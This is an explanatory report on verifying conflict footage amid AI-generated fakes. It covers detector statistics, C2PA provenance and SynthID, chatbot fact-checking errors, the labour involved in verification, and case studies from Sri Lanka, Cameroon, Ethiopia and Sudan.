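| **Chance that a cleared clip is real** | 765 ÷ 780 = 0.98 | 340 ÷ 430 = 0.79 |

When fakes are rare, most flagged clips are real, because the detector wrongly flags 15% of the many real clips and correctly flags 85% of the few fakes. If the coordinator discarded every flagged clip in the first column, she would lose 135 real recordings to avoid 85 fakes. When fakes are common, a flagged clip is much more likely to be fake, but so are about a fifth of the cleared clips.

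The table applies Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. With *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of fakes the detector catches and *c* for the share of real clips it clears, the chance that a flagged clip is fake is

*b* × *s* ÷ (*b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)).

The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag from this detector multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. At a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9 and become about 0.63 to 1, or a probability of 0.39.

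If compression has left the detector catching only 60% of fakes and clearing only 60% of real clips, a flag multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 1.5, which raises a 10% chance to about 14%. The coordinator has learned very little, even though the tool may have displayed a confident red label. If the tool can't analyse the file, she should usually keep her original estimate. That failure isn't a sign of forgery, because genuine videos from places with poor connections are often the most compressed.

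Running a second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If both were 85% accurate, two independent flags would raise the probability that the footage is fake from 0.10 to 0.78. But a poor-quality copy can mislead both tools, so the real gain is probably smaller.

She also has to choose a base rate. The fact-checkers' figures of 15–20% are probably too high for an ordinary inbox. She can reasonably use a lower figure for a clip from a volunteer she has known for years than for one from an anonymous account that posts war videos every hour. Whether 0.39 or 0.89 is high enough to act on depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

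Gregory advises organisations to publish their doubts, for example by saying that the technical analysis gave 85% confidence and explaining how human reporting fills the gap. That is good advice as long as they don't take the 85% from the tool's advertised accuracy. Fact-checkers often told WITNESS that detectors' confidence scores were hard to interpret.

WITNESS designed the TRIED benchmark with such problems in mind, as a checklist for judging detectors rather than a set of test files. It covers performance on real-world material, clarity of results, access, fairness, upkeep and how well a tool fits with other checks. Before an emergency, an agency can ask a supplier some of the same questions, such as whether the developers trained the tool on compressed video from messaging apps, when they last updated it, and what happens to footage of identifiable victims that staff upload.

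### What provenance records show

A provenance record can avoid the guesswork because it contains information left by whoever or whatever made the file. The most widely adopted format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. A C2PA manifest is a set of signed statements about where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The signature is tied to the file mathematically, so software can detect later changes to the parts it covers. If a phone had signed the village video and the record had survived, the coordinator could learn what kind of device recorded it and when.

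She will probably find no manifest, because recording one is optional and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". A missing manifest should barely change her estimate, since most genuine videos from the valley would lack one too.

An intact manifest does not prove that a scene was real, because a camera will sign a staged one too. The film of the Syrian boy, which was shot in Malta, could have carried an intact record. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, also found that attackers could make the records themselves misleading. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in a part of the file that the signature does not protect. When the team changed the location, a checking tool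 displayed the false one without a warning. Someone could use this to present a genuine, signed photograph of one flooded valley as a photograph of another. The team could also replace the time stamp without detection.

Tools for checking provenance records can also give conflicting results. An outside tester got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Adobe's tool still showed the signature as valid after that, while another approved tool rejected it. Records can also expire. An image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. An archive that may wait years for a trial should therefore save the result of the check along with the file.

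Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism or legal evidence. Newer versions of C2PA include some of their suggestions, but they say the April 2026 specification addressed none of their concerns. Because their demonstrations involve deliberate tampering, the results give less reason to doubt a file that came straight from a trusted colleague's phone.

SynthID, from Google DeepMind, embeds an invisible watermark in the pixels or sound when an AI system produces the material, so the mark can survive a screenshot that would remove a manifest. Gregory said much of the AI material from the Iran war shows up as AI-made when he runs it through the tool. Snopes, the fact-checking site, uses SynthID in nearly all its articles about fake images but recommends against using it as the only source. When a false picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital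 bed spread in July 2026, Snopes found the watermark in it. Detection works only if the generator added a mark and the tool can read it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026).

Both systems have spread quickly. Google builds C2PA signing into Pixel cameras, and in May 2026 OpenAI announced that it had added SynthID to its generative tools, while the speech company ElevenLabs and the Korean firm Kakao were adopting it too, according to Indicator. European Union rules on labelling AI content took effect on 2 August 2026, as RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports. The coordinator would need to know how much of the footage that reaches a relief office still carries a readable record, which these announcements do not show. Someone who wants to deceive her can also use a generator that adds no mark, and Indicator has found websites that claim to remove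 SynthID.

OpenAI's Verify, a public web page, checks uploaded files for the company's C2PA records and for SynthID. If it finds either signal, an OpenAI tool probably processed the file. OpenAI says the result does not show how much the tool changed, so a survivor who used ChatGPT to sharpen a dark photograph could get the same result as a forger who invented the scene. If Verify finds nothing, the picture may be genuine, it may come from another company's generator, or cropping or compression may have removed its mark. Verify accepts images, audio and PDFs but not video, so the coordinator could not use it on the village clip. To check whether Google's models made the clip, she could upload it to Gemini and ask.

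### When the record identifies the person filming

A provenance record could endanger the person who filmed the barrier. The time, place and device details that help an investigator would also help the army find out who was standing on the bank. *Industrialized Deception* (2026) notes that embedded location and identity data pose a particular risk to activists and whistleblowers. WITNESS (2026) launched a report in July 2026 that uses seven scenarios to examine how governments and others could abuse C2PA. It warns that metadata trails, signing certificates and statements of identity can expose journalists and human rights defenders through bad laws, control of the system's design or careless implementation.

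This danger explains some of the weaknesses described above. C2PA lets phones leave the location outside the signature so that people can remove it. It also makes checks for revoked certificates optional, partly because such a check could reveal who is looking at a file. Golaszewski and colleagues think better engineering could solve both problems, for instance by adding another signature when someone removes the location. Until then, a rights group can keep the signed original in a secure archive and publish a copy without the record. Outsiders then have to take the group's word for what the original contains, unless a court inspects it under protection.

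### Why a chatbot is a poor judge

Someone in a hurry may ask a chatbot whether a video is real. Gemini may check for a SynthID watermark, and finding one is useful evidence that AI was used. But if the chatbot finds no watermark, or the person asks where the clip was filmed, it may answer from its interpretation of the images and whatever it finds online. That answer can sound just as certain as one based on a watermark.

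In February 2026, Full Fact began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims it was checking, just before publishing its own articles. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. One concerned a widely shared image that appeared to show graves for victims of the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in which Iranian authorities said 168 people died. Siwei Lyu, a digital forensics expert, told Full Fact that the image was AI-generated, and the account that posted the earliest copy had said the same. Grok and one Gemini model still called it a real photograph. Satellite images did show damage around a school in the town, so anyone who later exposed the fake would have been wrong to conclude that no strike had happened.

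Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake, misidentifying genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and repeated the error after Full Fact published its article.

The companies dispute how much the test shows. OpenAI said that Full Fact had used a developer connection rather than the normal ChatGPT and had supplied links to posts instead of the files themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retried them. Full Fact counted errors but did not report how many questions it asked, so its results cannot give an error rate. Other evidence also suggests that chatbots are unreliable. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the research group DFRLab analysed more than 100,000 posts in which X users asked Grok about the first three days of the 2025 Israel–Iran war,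 and found that the chatbot contradicted itself.

The wording of the question can also change the answer. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst, told PolitiFact (2026) that a chatbot's accuracy depends partly on phrasing and on how recent its training data are. Liang and colleagues found an extreme case in which one small model caught 85% of fakes when asked for a simple verdict and 6% when asked for a structured diagnosis of the same clips.

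Several chatbots gave corrected answers after Full Fact published its articles, which they often cited. The coordinator would be asking about the village video at midnight, before any fact-checker had looked at it. If a chatbot's answer matched a fact-check the next morning, it might only be repeating that fact-check.

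## How much time and labour does verification take?

Organisations seldom publish how long it takes them to verify footage. When they do, they may be reporting working time, which is the hours people spend on an item, or calendar time, which runs from the item's arrival until somebody can use the result. Calendar time includes nights, weekends and days spent waiting for a witness to reply. The coordinator needs the calendar time, while someone deciding how many analysts to hire needs the working time.

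### Published figures

Amnesty International has published the most detailed counts of working time, although they cover satellite images and documents rather than video. On its Decoders platform, staff split large jobs into small tasks for online volunteers. Amnesty's *Large-scale Investigations Powered by Thousands of Digital Volunteers Worldwide* (2019) describes how 3,000 volunteers used satellite images of Raqqa, in Syria, to date the destruction of each ruined building, and the Internet Health Report gives the hours they spent. Volunteers also compared old and new images of villages in Darfur, according to Open Data Kosovo's *Amnesty Decoders*. In the platform's first project, they read case documents and answered a few questions about each, as Amnesty staff explained on Exposing the Invisible, a website about investigative methods.

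The nearest thing to a timed trial of footage verification is a four-day hackathon that Bellingcat ran in London in January 2019 with the Global Legal Action Network, a group of human rights lawyers. According to Waters (2022), in *Bellingcat's Yemen Project*, more than 40 journalists, technologists and lawyers trained for a day and then spent three days investigating 100 airstrikes that the Saudi-led coalition had allegedly carried out in Yemen. They planned to write a full report on each strike but ran out of time.

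Human Rights Watch has an eight-person digital investigations team in London, Berlin, Geneva and California. According to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026), the organisation published its report on the attack on a primary school in southern Iran a week after the event. During that week the team verified scores of videos and photographs and compared new satellite images of the school and a nearby cemetery with images from the previous 25 years.

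Simpler checks can be quicker. Eliot Higgins, the founder of Bellingcat, told CJR that the group might otherwise have waited 24 hours to publish an article on each of two shootings in the United States. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that in April 2026 Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify identified a supposed photograph of Iran's crackdown on protesters as AI-made within hours. He had noticed nonsensical Persian shop signs and bodies with anatomical errors.

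| Task | Year | Time reported | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating the destruction of 11,200 buildings in Raqqa | By 2019 | Over 4,000 hours | Working time, published total |
| Checking 326,000 km² of Darfur for destroyed villages | From 2016 | Over 10,000 hours | Working time, published total |
| Reading human rights documents, in 12,500 small tasks | 2016 | Over 1,000 hours | Working time, published total |
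| Investigating 100 alleged airstrikes in Yemen | 2019 | Over 40 people for three days, unfinished | Working time, estimated from attendance |
| Amnesty's tear-gas project, with 500 videos | 2020 | 18 months | Calendar time, organisation's account |
| Report on the Iranian school attack | 2026 | One week | Calendar time, press report |
| Report on civilian killings in Burkina Faso | 2026 | Two years | Calendar time, press report |
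| Article on a shooting in the United States | 2026 | About 24 hours | Calendar time, practitioner's account |
| Identifying one AI-made image | 2026 | "Within hours" | Calendar time, press report |

All of these figures come from rights groups and journalists rather than UN investigators, and none is a measure of how long a person spent on a single video. The rates calculated from them differ widely because the tasks were different. The Raqqa volunteers needed about 21 minutes per building, or seven seconds for each of 2 million images. They could work that fast because they were answering one narrow question and the app already showed the images as a timeline. The documents took about five minutes per task, but at least five people reviewed each one, so the total was about 24 minutes per document.

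The Yemen teams were much slower. Forty people worked for three days, which is 120 person-days or more than one per strike, and this was not enough to finish the reports. For each strike they had to find and save the footage, establish the place and time, and identify the target and the munition. Some participants did not know the archiving software or forgot to use it. Technical problems kept Yemeni journalists from joining by video link, so the teams had little local knowledge. Waters also blames inconsistent writing styles for the unfinished reports. An experienced team with Yemeni colleagues might have needed less time, so the figure is a rough guide to the labour needed to document an incident.

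If all eight people at Human Rights Watch had worked only on the school, they would have spent eight working weeks on it in one calendar week. They probably had other cases, but colleagues outside the team probably helped. According to Amnesty International's *Organising Open Source Volunteers* (2022), an investigation usually involves at least six people, and more than three times as many when student volunteers join. The students meet weekly, so a question raised at one session can wait until the next, which may help explain why the tear-gas project took so long.

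In the village case, the rights group should therefore expect several people to need days or weeks to document what happened at the barrier. The group can do the same amount of work and still shorten the coordinator's wait by passing on each result as soon as it is firm. Bellingcat did something similar after the shootings of Alex Pretti and Renee Good, publishing its findings as it made them because it expected false statements from the US government.

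She could not plan around outside forensic help because WITNESS's *Our Work on AI* promises "timely" analysis from its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force but gives no usual turnaround. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* reports that the Force's small pilot drew on about 40 experts, so a lot of labour was available for each clip.

### Why a short check can take days

A clip that takes ninety minutes to check may wait for days before anyone opens it. The first delay is triage, or deciding what to check first. In GIJN's *How BBC Experts Confirmed Hundreds Killed in Iran’s Protest Crackdown* (2026), Sardarizadeh says he would rather spend his team's time on a video with 5 or 10 million views than on one with 2,000. That makes sense for a newsroom trying to limit the spread of false claims. A relief agency should instead rank clips by what depends on them. Ranking by views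 would put the village video last, because it arrived in a private message and may have no public views.

Analysts then have to work out which items show the same thing. BBC Verify received 392 photographs from a mortuary in south Tehran after the killings of January 2026, but confirmed 326 individuals. Some bodies were too badly injured to identify, and relatives had photographed others from several angles.

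Translation adds further delay when few people on a team know the language. At the University of Essex, where Amnesty trains some of its student volunteers, students with the right language skills had to work across several teams. Translation tools often miss slang, so volunteers also build lists of search terms from local news articles and native speakers.

Investigators have to wait for sources who are offline. During Iran's internet blackout in January, some people could connect for only half an hour to an hour at a time, and they used those periods to send videos and accounts to the BBC. Sardarizadeh expected a torrent of footage once the blackout ended. An outage like this delays the evidence, which then arrives all at once for the same few analysts to check.

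A second person usually reviews the result. Malachy Browne told CJR that the New York Times team that investigated the 2023 explosion at Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza was fairly confident early on, but put its analysis through repeated editorial checks because the story was so contentious. Other newsrooms had reached conflicting conclusions from the same material, which suggests the extra review was worthwhile.

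Verification can also create more work. Amnesty International had to preserve, document and verify every new video that its tear-gas volunteers found along the way. Sometimes it is best to stop working on a video. One student team could not work out where a night-time video of violence against protesters in Colombia was filmed, even after asking Colombian friends about the dialect, so they moved on to videos that showed the same abuse and were easier to locate. The student coordinators say there is no universal rule for when to give up, but they suggest letting a colleague try first.

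### How AI-made material adds work

Describing the Yemen project in 2022, Waters called digital manipulation rare and treated old or mislabelled footage as the main problem. *Approaching Visual Investigations in the Age of AI Manipulation*, a briefing note on a November 2025 talk by Giancarlo Fiorella of Bellingcat, reports that the established methods still work but that investigators increasingly meet AI-generated material they cannot verify. They may spend hours on such a clip and end up with nothing they can publish. They also need longer to validate genuine footage, and they need more evidence before publishing because a premature conclusion could damage their reputation. Fiorella gave no figures for the extra time, but the older figures in the table probably understate what the same work would take now.

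A modest increase in the time each check takes can greatly lengthen the wait when a team is already busy. In an illustrative case, three analysts at the rights group each have six hours a day for verification and a clip takes 90 minutes on average, so they can clear 12 clips a day. If 20 arrive each day, the backlog grows by eight a day, and after five days a new clip has 40 ahead of it and waits more than three days. If software recognises five of each day's 20 clips as copies, the backlog grows by only three a day, and the wait after five days is little more than one day. But if suspicion of AI also raises the average check to two hours, the analysts clear only nine clips a day, and the wait is again more than three days, as long as it was without the software.

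Some of the extra work comes from having to prove that real footage is real. Wojciak and anlen found that this takes deeper technical analysis than exposing a fake, and also requires knowledge of the local context. In one of their cases, fact-checkers wanted to know whether a leaked recording really featured the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure. One team of experts generated an AI version of his voice and compared it with the recording. Fact-checkers now ask for fuller explanations even when a fake is obvious, as with a video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, so they can show readers how the experts know.

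A denial can create verification work where there was little doubt before. During Ghana's 2024 election campaign, several videos from different angles showed the vice-presidential candidate Matthew Opoku Prempeh promising to return seized excavators to small-scale miners, and his words were the same in all of them. His campaign team called the footage doctored. Agunwa and Cobbinah (2025) recount that the broadcaster GHOne asked two sign-language interpreters what the interpreter on stage had signed, and got two different answers. Four expert teams from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force then reviewed the footage, and none found evidence of AI manipulation.

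*How AI Content Detection Is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) reports that people circulated technical-looking analyses, such as a supposed heatmap of a photograph, to discredit authentic evidence during the 2026 Iran war. An investigator answering such an analysis has to check the photograph and explain what is wrong with the analysis, which may have taken only a few minutes to make.

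### Less to compare and fewer people to do it

The recordings and satellite images that investigators compare with a clip have become harder to get in some conflicts. Analysts lost a quick way to date damage when Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. If the nearest available images are two weeks apart, analysts can say only that a building collapsed between those dates.

Substitute satellite images also need checking. Early in the Iran war, the Chinese company MizarVision published satellite images of the region. Krishna Karra of Bloomberg News told CJR that many were other companies' images that had been recoloured or sharpened with AI. An analyst who compared a video with one of the sharpened images might rely on detail that no satellite had recorded.

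More of the remaining footage circulates in closed groups. Robert Trafford of Forensic Architecture, a research agency that reconstructs abuses, told CJR that most of its Gaza material now comes through channels such as Telegram groups, partly thanks to people who already trust the team. An agency without such contacts when a crisis begins will need time to build them.

Money also limits what organisations can check. Manisha Ganguly of the Guardian said she started with little more than a laptop and a phone, but the work now requires very expensive software. Hadi Al Khatib of Mnemonic said his organisation needs more funding for specialists who can identify new weapons, because conflicts are escalating in several regions at once. Some large newsrooms are cutting back. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *When seeing is no longer believing* that the BBC recently closed its social media investigations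 unit, which was separate from BBC Verify.

There is also a limit to how much graphic material one person should watch. For the mortuary photographs, BBC Verify ensured that no one person looked at all the bodies, restricted viewing time and gave the team some time off afterwards. Amnesty's student volunteers add descriptions so that colleagues know what a file contains, turn off the sound when they don't need it and avoid watching in full screen. At Cambridge, a welfare officer meets each volunteer every term. McBrien's *The Archive as Activism* reports that Mnemonic's staff concentrate on details such as street signs where they can, and that the organisation arranges regular therapy for those who need it. These precautions mean that each investigation needs more people and more breaks, but a manager who skips them to meet a deadline may lose analysts.

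### Archives too large to watch

In May 2021, the Syrian Archive held enough footage to play for an estimated 40 years without a break, according to an audit of its data reported by Deutch and McAvoy in *40 years’ Worth of Footage from Syria Alone*. Amnesty equated the Raqqa volunteers' 4,000 hours with two and a half years of full-time work, which implies a working year of 1,600 hours. At that rate, one person would need about 220 years to watch the Syrian footage once, without pausing to verify any of it.

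The Bangladesh Protest Archive is much smaller, but nobody could check it quickly by hand either. WITNESS and the Bangladeshi group Activate Rights created it after Sheikh Hasina's government tried to suppress the July 2024 uprising by force. It holds more than 10,000 images and videos, many of which show police firing at protesters. Eron, Edwards and Issacharoff write in *Using LLMs for Large-scale Video Analysis* that researchers often need months to annotate a collection of this kind by hand.

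The archive's researchers used VSIN, an AI platform for visual investigations, to help reconstruct the violence in Uttara, a district of Dhaka. VSIN first groups copies of the same video, including shortened and degraded ones, and proposes one as the original based on length and quality. Researchers then confirm the choice, which matters because a copy sharpened with AI might look better than the real original.

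The researchers can then set up a chain of questions so that if the software finds people in uniform, for example, it can check whether they used weapons. The software also transcribes speech in several languages, marks the moments when a weapon appears, and matches faces and voices across files without naming anyone. AI models, including Google's Gemini, describe each 30-second clip, so a researcher can search the collection for "pink shirt" and get a list of moments to watch.

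Gemini also suggests locations. It correctly identified a petrol station in Barishal although part of the name on the sign was illegible. But it placed one video at Sheikh Borhanuddin College because of a sign that only marked the road leading there, and it placed an image in Fulbaria because a police box bore that name. The box belonged to the Fulbaria Traffic Zone, which extends into Chankharpul, where the picture was taken. Someone from Dhaka could spot both mistakes. A sign in the village video might point to the next village along the valley, and a team that trusted the software would take its boat to the wrong place.

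Researchers still had to verify every finding and decide what it meant. The software may detect that someone is in handcuffs, but a person with legal knowledge has to judge whether the arrest was lawful. Researchers also have to word their instructions carefully. A model told to document a student uprising may describe a man as a protester, while one told to look for threats to public order may describe him as a rioter. Either description could influence a researcher who reads it before watching the footage. The model's own estimate of its confidence is not reliable.

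Eron and colleagues say that VSIN helped researchers find relevant footage faster, but do not say how many hours it saved. Issacharoff created the platform, so an independent measurement would be useful. Similar claims about other tools also lack timings. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, reports that software trained to find UK-made cluster munitions in videos of airstrikes saves time, although experts must still check what it flags and its precision was unclear. In 2022, a different system searched more than 3 million Syrian Archive videos and found over 1,000 showing one type of cluster bomb, according to Ars Electronica. People could hardly have searched that many videos by hand, but the result does not show how many such videos the software missed.

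An archive could measure how much time the software saves by giving the same batch of clips to two groups of researchers, only one of which has the software. It would need to count the time that group spends correcting wrong locations as well as the time it saves on searching, and compare how many relevant clips each group finds.

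## How long has action waited when genuine footage was doubted?

Slow verification of footage does harm only if someone would have acted on a faster check. When a government calls an atrocity video fake and years pass without a trial, the delay may be due to doubt about the video, but investigators may also have been unable to reach the place, or governments with influence over the perpetrators may have been unwilling to use that influence.

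One way to tell these causes apart is to look at what happened after independent experts confirmed the footage. If action soon followed, doubt was probably delaying it, but if little changed, something else was in the way as well. This test can understate the effect of a denial, because public attention may have moved on by the time the experts report. It still gives a rough idea of how much of a long delay doubt could explain.

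Four cases have dates that are clear enough to compare. The first three happened before today's AI video generators existed.

| Case | Footage appears | Response of the accused | Independent confirmation | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executions in Sri Lanka | 25 August 2009 | Government says in September 2009 that the video is fake | 7 January 2010, and a longer version on 26 April 2011 | UN human rights office reports on the war, 16 September 2015 |
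| Killings in northern Cameroon | 10 July 2018 | Government calls it "fake news" within two days | 12 July 2018, in more detail on 24 September | Seven arrests by late September 2018, sentences on 21 September 2020 |
| Mahbere Dego, Ethiopia | Early March 2021 | Government says on 2 April 2021 that social media posts are not evidence | 1 April 2021 | UN Human Rights Council sets up an inquiry into the whole war, 17 December 2021 |
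| El Fasher, Sudan | 26 October 2025 | Leader admits "violations" on 29 October | By 30 October 2025 | International Criminal Court says on 3 November that it is gathering evidence |

### Sri Lanka: twenty months of argument, then four more years

In August 2009, three months after Sri Lanka's government defeated the Tamil Tigers, Britain's Channel 4 News broadcast about a minute of video that appeared to show soldiers shooting naked, blindfolded prisoners. An exile group, Journalists for Democracy in Sri Lanka, had supplied it. The government said its investigations had "scientifically established beyond any doubt" that the video was fake, according to Press Gazette's *C4 News footage of Sri Lankan executions vindicated by UN report* (2010).

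Philip Alston, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (an unpaid independent expert), did not immediately declare the video genuine. Two of the government's four experts belonged to the army whose conduct was in question, so he could not call the group's work impartial. But UN News' *Sri Lanka should permit impartial probe into alleged execution video* reported that he accepted they had raised issues that needed investigating before anyone could reasonably call the video authentic. In early November he asked three American specialists in video, pathology and firearms to examine it without pay, and he announced their findings on 7 January 2010. The examination took about nine weeks, and ten weeks had already passed before it began.

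The reports attached to Alston (2010), in *Technical Note*, show how that time was spent. The video analyst, Jeff Spivack, used a Nokia phone and a Sony camcorder side by side to film someone firing an AK-47. He then converted the camcorder recording to the phone's format with several commercial programs, to test the government's theory that someone had filmed the scene on a good camera and disguised it. None could reproduce the variable frame rate of the disputed file. A government expert had also claimed that the sound of the first shot lagged the picture by more than 1.5 seconds, which would suggest dubbing. Spivack measured a lag of about a tenth of a second.

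Even so, Spivack warned that experts can rarely authenticate a recording with high certainty when they don't know where it came from. Alston therefore reported "strong indications" of authenticity and listed what the experts could not explain. The file bore a date in July 2009, two months after the fighting ended. The letter "A" filled the last 17 frames. One victim's leg stayed upright after he seemed to have died, and another body moved for no obvious reason.

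The government then relied on these admitted gaps to reject the finding. An organisation that publishes its doubts, as Sam Gregory of WITNESS advises, should expect the accused to quote them. In this case the candour later proved useful. In November 2010, Channel 4 gave Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, a five-minute version of the video, and the experts found an explanation for each gap. A bullet had passed through one victim and hit the man beside him, and the upright leg was resting against the other one. The date was probably when someone made a simple edit on a phone, and that edit could also have added the letter. Heyns (2011), in *Investigations into a video footage*, argued that the experts had shown they were not out to prove a point by marking these questions as open before anyone could know the answers.

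This second examination ended on 26 April 2011, twenty months after the broadcast. Heyns called what the video showed "definitive war crimes" and asked for both a domestic and an international investigation. He noted that neither the attorney general nor Sri Lanka's reconciliation commission seemed to have considered the video seriously. In September 2015, the UN human rights office published its own investigation of the war, which found "patterns of grave violations" (Channel 4 News, 2015). A month later, *Sri Lanka killings* (Macrae, 2015) described the leaked draft of an inquiry that Sri Lanka's government had ordered, which concluded that the footage was "unlikely to be faked". By then Mahinda Rajapaksa, whose government had issued the denials, was no longer president.

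Doubt about authenticity can therefore directly account for at most twenty of the 73 months between the broadcast and the UN report, just over a quarter. The rest of the wait came after the experts had answered every question the government had raised. No rescue depended on the result, because the war had ended before the broadcast, but the delay may still have hurt the chances of a trial. Heyns asked for the process to move quickly so that witnesses, suspects and evidence would not disappear.

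### Cameroon: an army that could identify its own men

On 10 July 2018, a video appeared on social media in which men in uniform led two women and two small children down a dusty road, blindfolded them and shot them. Cameroon's communications minister called it fake news. Two days after the video appeared, Amnesty International's *Credible evidence that Army personnel responsible for shocking extrajudicial executions* (2018) disputed this. The killers carried Galil rifles, which only a small part of the army used in that area. The ministry said the soldiers' mismatched clothing showed that the video was fake, but Amnesty had already verified other footage of soldiers in the region wearing the same mixture of uniforms, T-shirts and flip-flops. The man filming also addressed two of the men by rank and nickname.

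When Amnesty published, it described the evidence as credible and the date of the killings as unclear. The government had by then announced an investigation. On 24 September, BBC Africa Eye and Amnesty released a much fuller reconstruction. According to The Intercept (2018), it placed the killings near the town of Zelevet between 20 March and 5 April 2015 and named three of the gunmen.

All three were already on the government's list of seven arrested soldiers, so the arrests did not depend on the ten weeks of detailed public analysis. Cameroon's army could recognise its own men from their faces, their nicknames and its own records, without satellite images or shadow measurements. A government that says it doubts footage of its soldiers is often better placed than anyone else to find out whether it is genuine.

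The trial began in August 2019. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that a military court convicted five of the seven men a year later and sentenced four to ten years in prison. According to BBC's *Cameroon soldiers jailed for killing women and children*, the fifth received two years for filming and sharing the video, which had brought the killings to light. The trial was closed, and nobody outside the court knows how it weighed the footage. Slow military proceedings seem to account for most of the 26 months between the video and the sentences, since the official denial had lasted only weeks.

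The United States, which had authorised about $200 million in security aid for Cameroon since 2015, also had to decide how to respond to the video. In July, a Pentagon spokesperson said that she could not confirm the video's authenticity or whether the men were soldiers. After the September reconstruction, she told The Intercept that nothing had changed. In the same article, a State Department spokesman cited Cameroon's arrest of seven people linked to the video as progress. This makes it hard to believe that technical uncertainty explained why the Pentagon would not confirm the video. An official's statement that footage cannot be confirmed can be accurate, and it can also be a way to avoid a decision.

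The longest delay in the case came before any of this. The killings took place more than three years before anyone posted the video.

### Mahbere Dego: four weeks of checking and no trial

In January 2021, Ethiopian soldiers fighting in the northern region of Tigray rounded up men and boys around the town of Mahbere Dego. Five clips of their execution at the edge of a cliff appeared online in early March. Outsiders had a reason to be careful because the clips were first published by Tigrai Media House, which is affiliated with the party the army was fighting.

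Amnesty International's *How to Crack Complex Geolocation Challenges* (2021) explains why the organisation, working with CNN, waited until 1 April to speak. It wanted to know where the killings had happened and who had carried them out, and would not publish without testimony from relatives or eyewitnesses. It also expected the government to dismiss anything it published. Its analysts narrowed the search to one stretch of escarpment, but the hills in Google Earth did not quite match those in the video. They built a 3D model and traced the mismatch to errors in Google's height data. BBC Africa Eye, Bellingcat and the news company Newsy investigated the clips separately and arrived at a spot about 250 metres away.

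The analysts later wrote that such precision had not been necessary and that spending more hours easing their doubts could have been counterproductive. Part of the four weeks may therefore have been what the IFRC calls over-validation. Finding witnesses was probably the harder task. The government had cut communications in Tigray for months, although the BBC's *Evidence suggests Ethiopian military carried out massacre in Tigray* includes a telephone interview with a resident who said the army had taken 73 men, including three of his relatives.

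The denials continued despite the evidence. On 2 April, the prime minister's office told CNN that social media posts "cannot be taken as evidence" whether or not Western media reported them. In its *Statement on the Alleged Massacre in Mahbere Dego, Tigray* (2021) the next day, the Ethiopian Embassy in London urged the media and the public not to speculate while investigations continued. An army spokesman said Tigrayan fighters had staged the scene with actors in stolen uniforms.

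One of the promised investigations was a joint inquiry by the UN human rights office and Ethiopia's state-funded human rights commission. Its 156-page report, published in November 2021, did not mention Mahbere Dego, according to New Lines Magazine's *The UN's Purblind Human Rights Reporting in Ethiopia*. The UN office said that security, operational and administrative problems had kept the team out of parts of Tigray. Critics blamed the partnership with a commission funded by one of the warring parties. Doubts about the video do not explain the omission, because three news organisations and Amnesty had located the site seven months before the report, and in June a new clip had surfaced in which a soldier named his own brigade and division.

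The UN Human Rights Council then created a separate body without Ethiopian involvement, the International Commission of Human Rights Experts on Ethiopia. In 2023 the commission reported that the government claimed to be making progress on justice for past abuses but had done little of substance. Its mandate ended that October. Verification took four weeks of a wait of more than two and a half years.

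Lack of access also made the doubt harder to resolve. For weeks after the killings, soldiers camped beside the cliff and told the victims' mothers that their sons were "busy working". Animals scattered the bodies before residents could reach them. By June, Mezzofiore, Polglase and colleagues could report only a few bones, a broken skull and some half-burned identity cards in *New video of Ethiopia massacre shows soldiers passing phone around*. An early visit by forensic experts could have settled within days whether the men in the video were actors.

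### El Fasher: footage confirmed within days

The capture of El Fasher, a city in Sudan, raises the same question at a time when AI video is common. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army since April 2023, took the city on 26 October 2025 after an 18-month siege. Very little information had come out of the city for months. Within hours of its capture, RSF fighters and others were posting videos of killings, according to the BBC's *'Our job is only killing'*.

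Investigators confirmed some of the El Fasher videos almost at once. BBC Verify identified an RSF commander known as Abu Lulu in footage of him shooting unarmed captives. The RSF announced his arrest on 30 October, after the BBC published its report, so BBC Verify must have finished within four days of the city's fall. In November, the Centre for Information Resilience's *Displacement, detentions, and killings following the RSF takeover of El Fasher* described nine videos of fighters shooting unarmed men, six of which its analysts had verified. They could also see one video's crowd of at least 100 detained men in a satellite image taken the same day.

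The analysts also corrected errors. One widely shared video of a building full of bodies was labeled as showing the Saudi Hospital, but CIR found that it was filmed in a university faculty building. The killings in the video were real, and the World Health Organization had reported on 28 October that at least 460 patients and their companions had also died at the hospital.

#### What the AI material was

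Fake and misleading material spread alongside the real footage. DW's *How fake content about the Sudan war spreads* (2025) examined a clip of a mother and child cowering before two soldiers' shadows. The clip carried the watermark of Khoubaib Ben Ziou, a self-described "Creative AI specialist", whose post of 28 October labelled it AI-generated. Miller (2025), in *Video Of Soldiers Menacing Mother And Child NOT Real Sudan Conflict Image*, found that Ben Ziou added the label a day after posting, by which time people could already have copied the clip without it. Another AI video, of a sobbing elderly woman, came from a TikTok account that produces many such clips about news events, according to EBU Spotlight.

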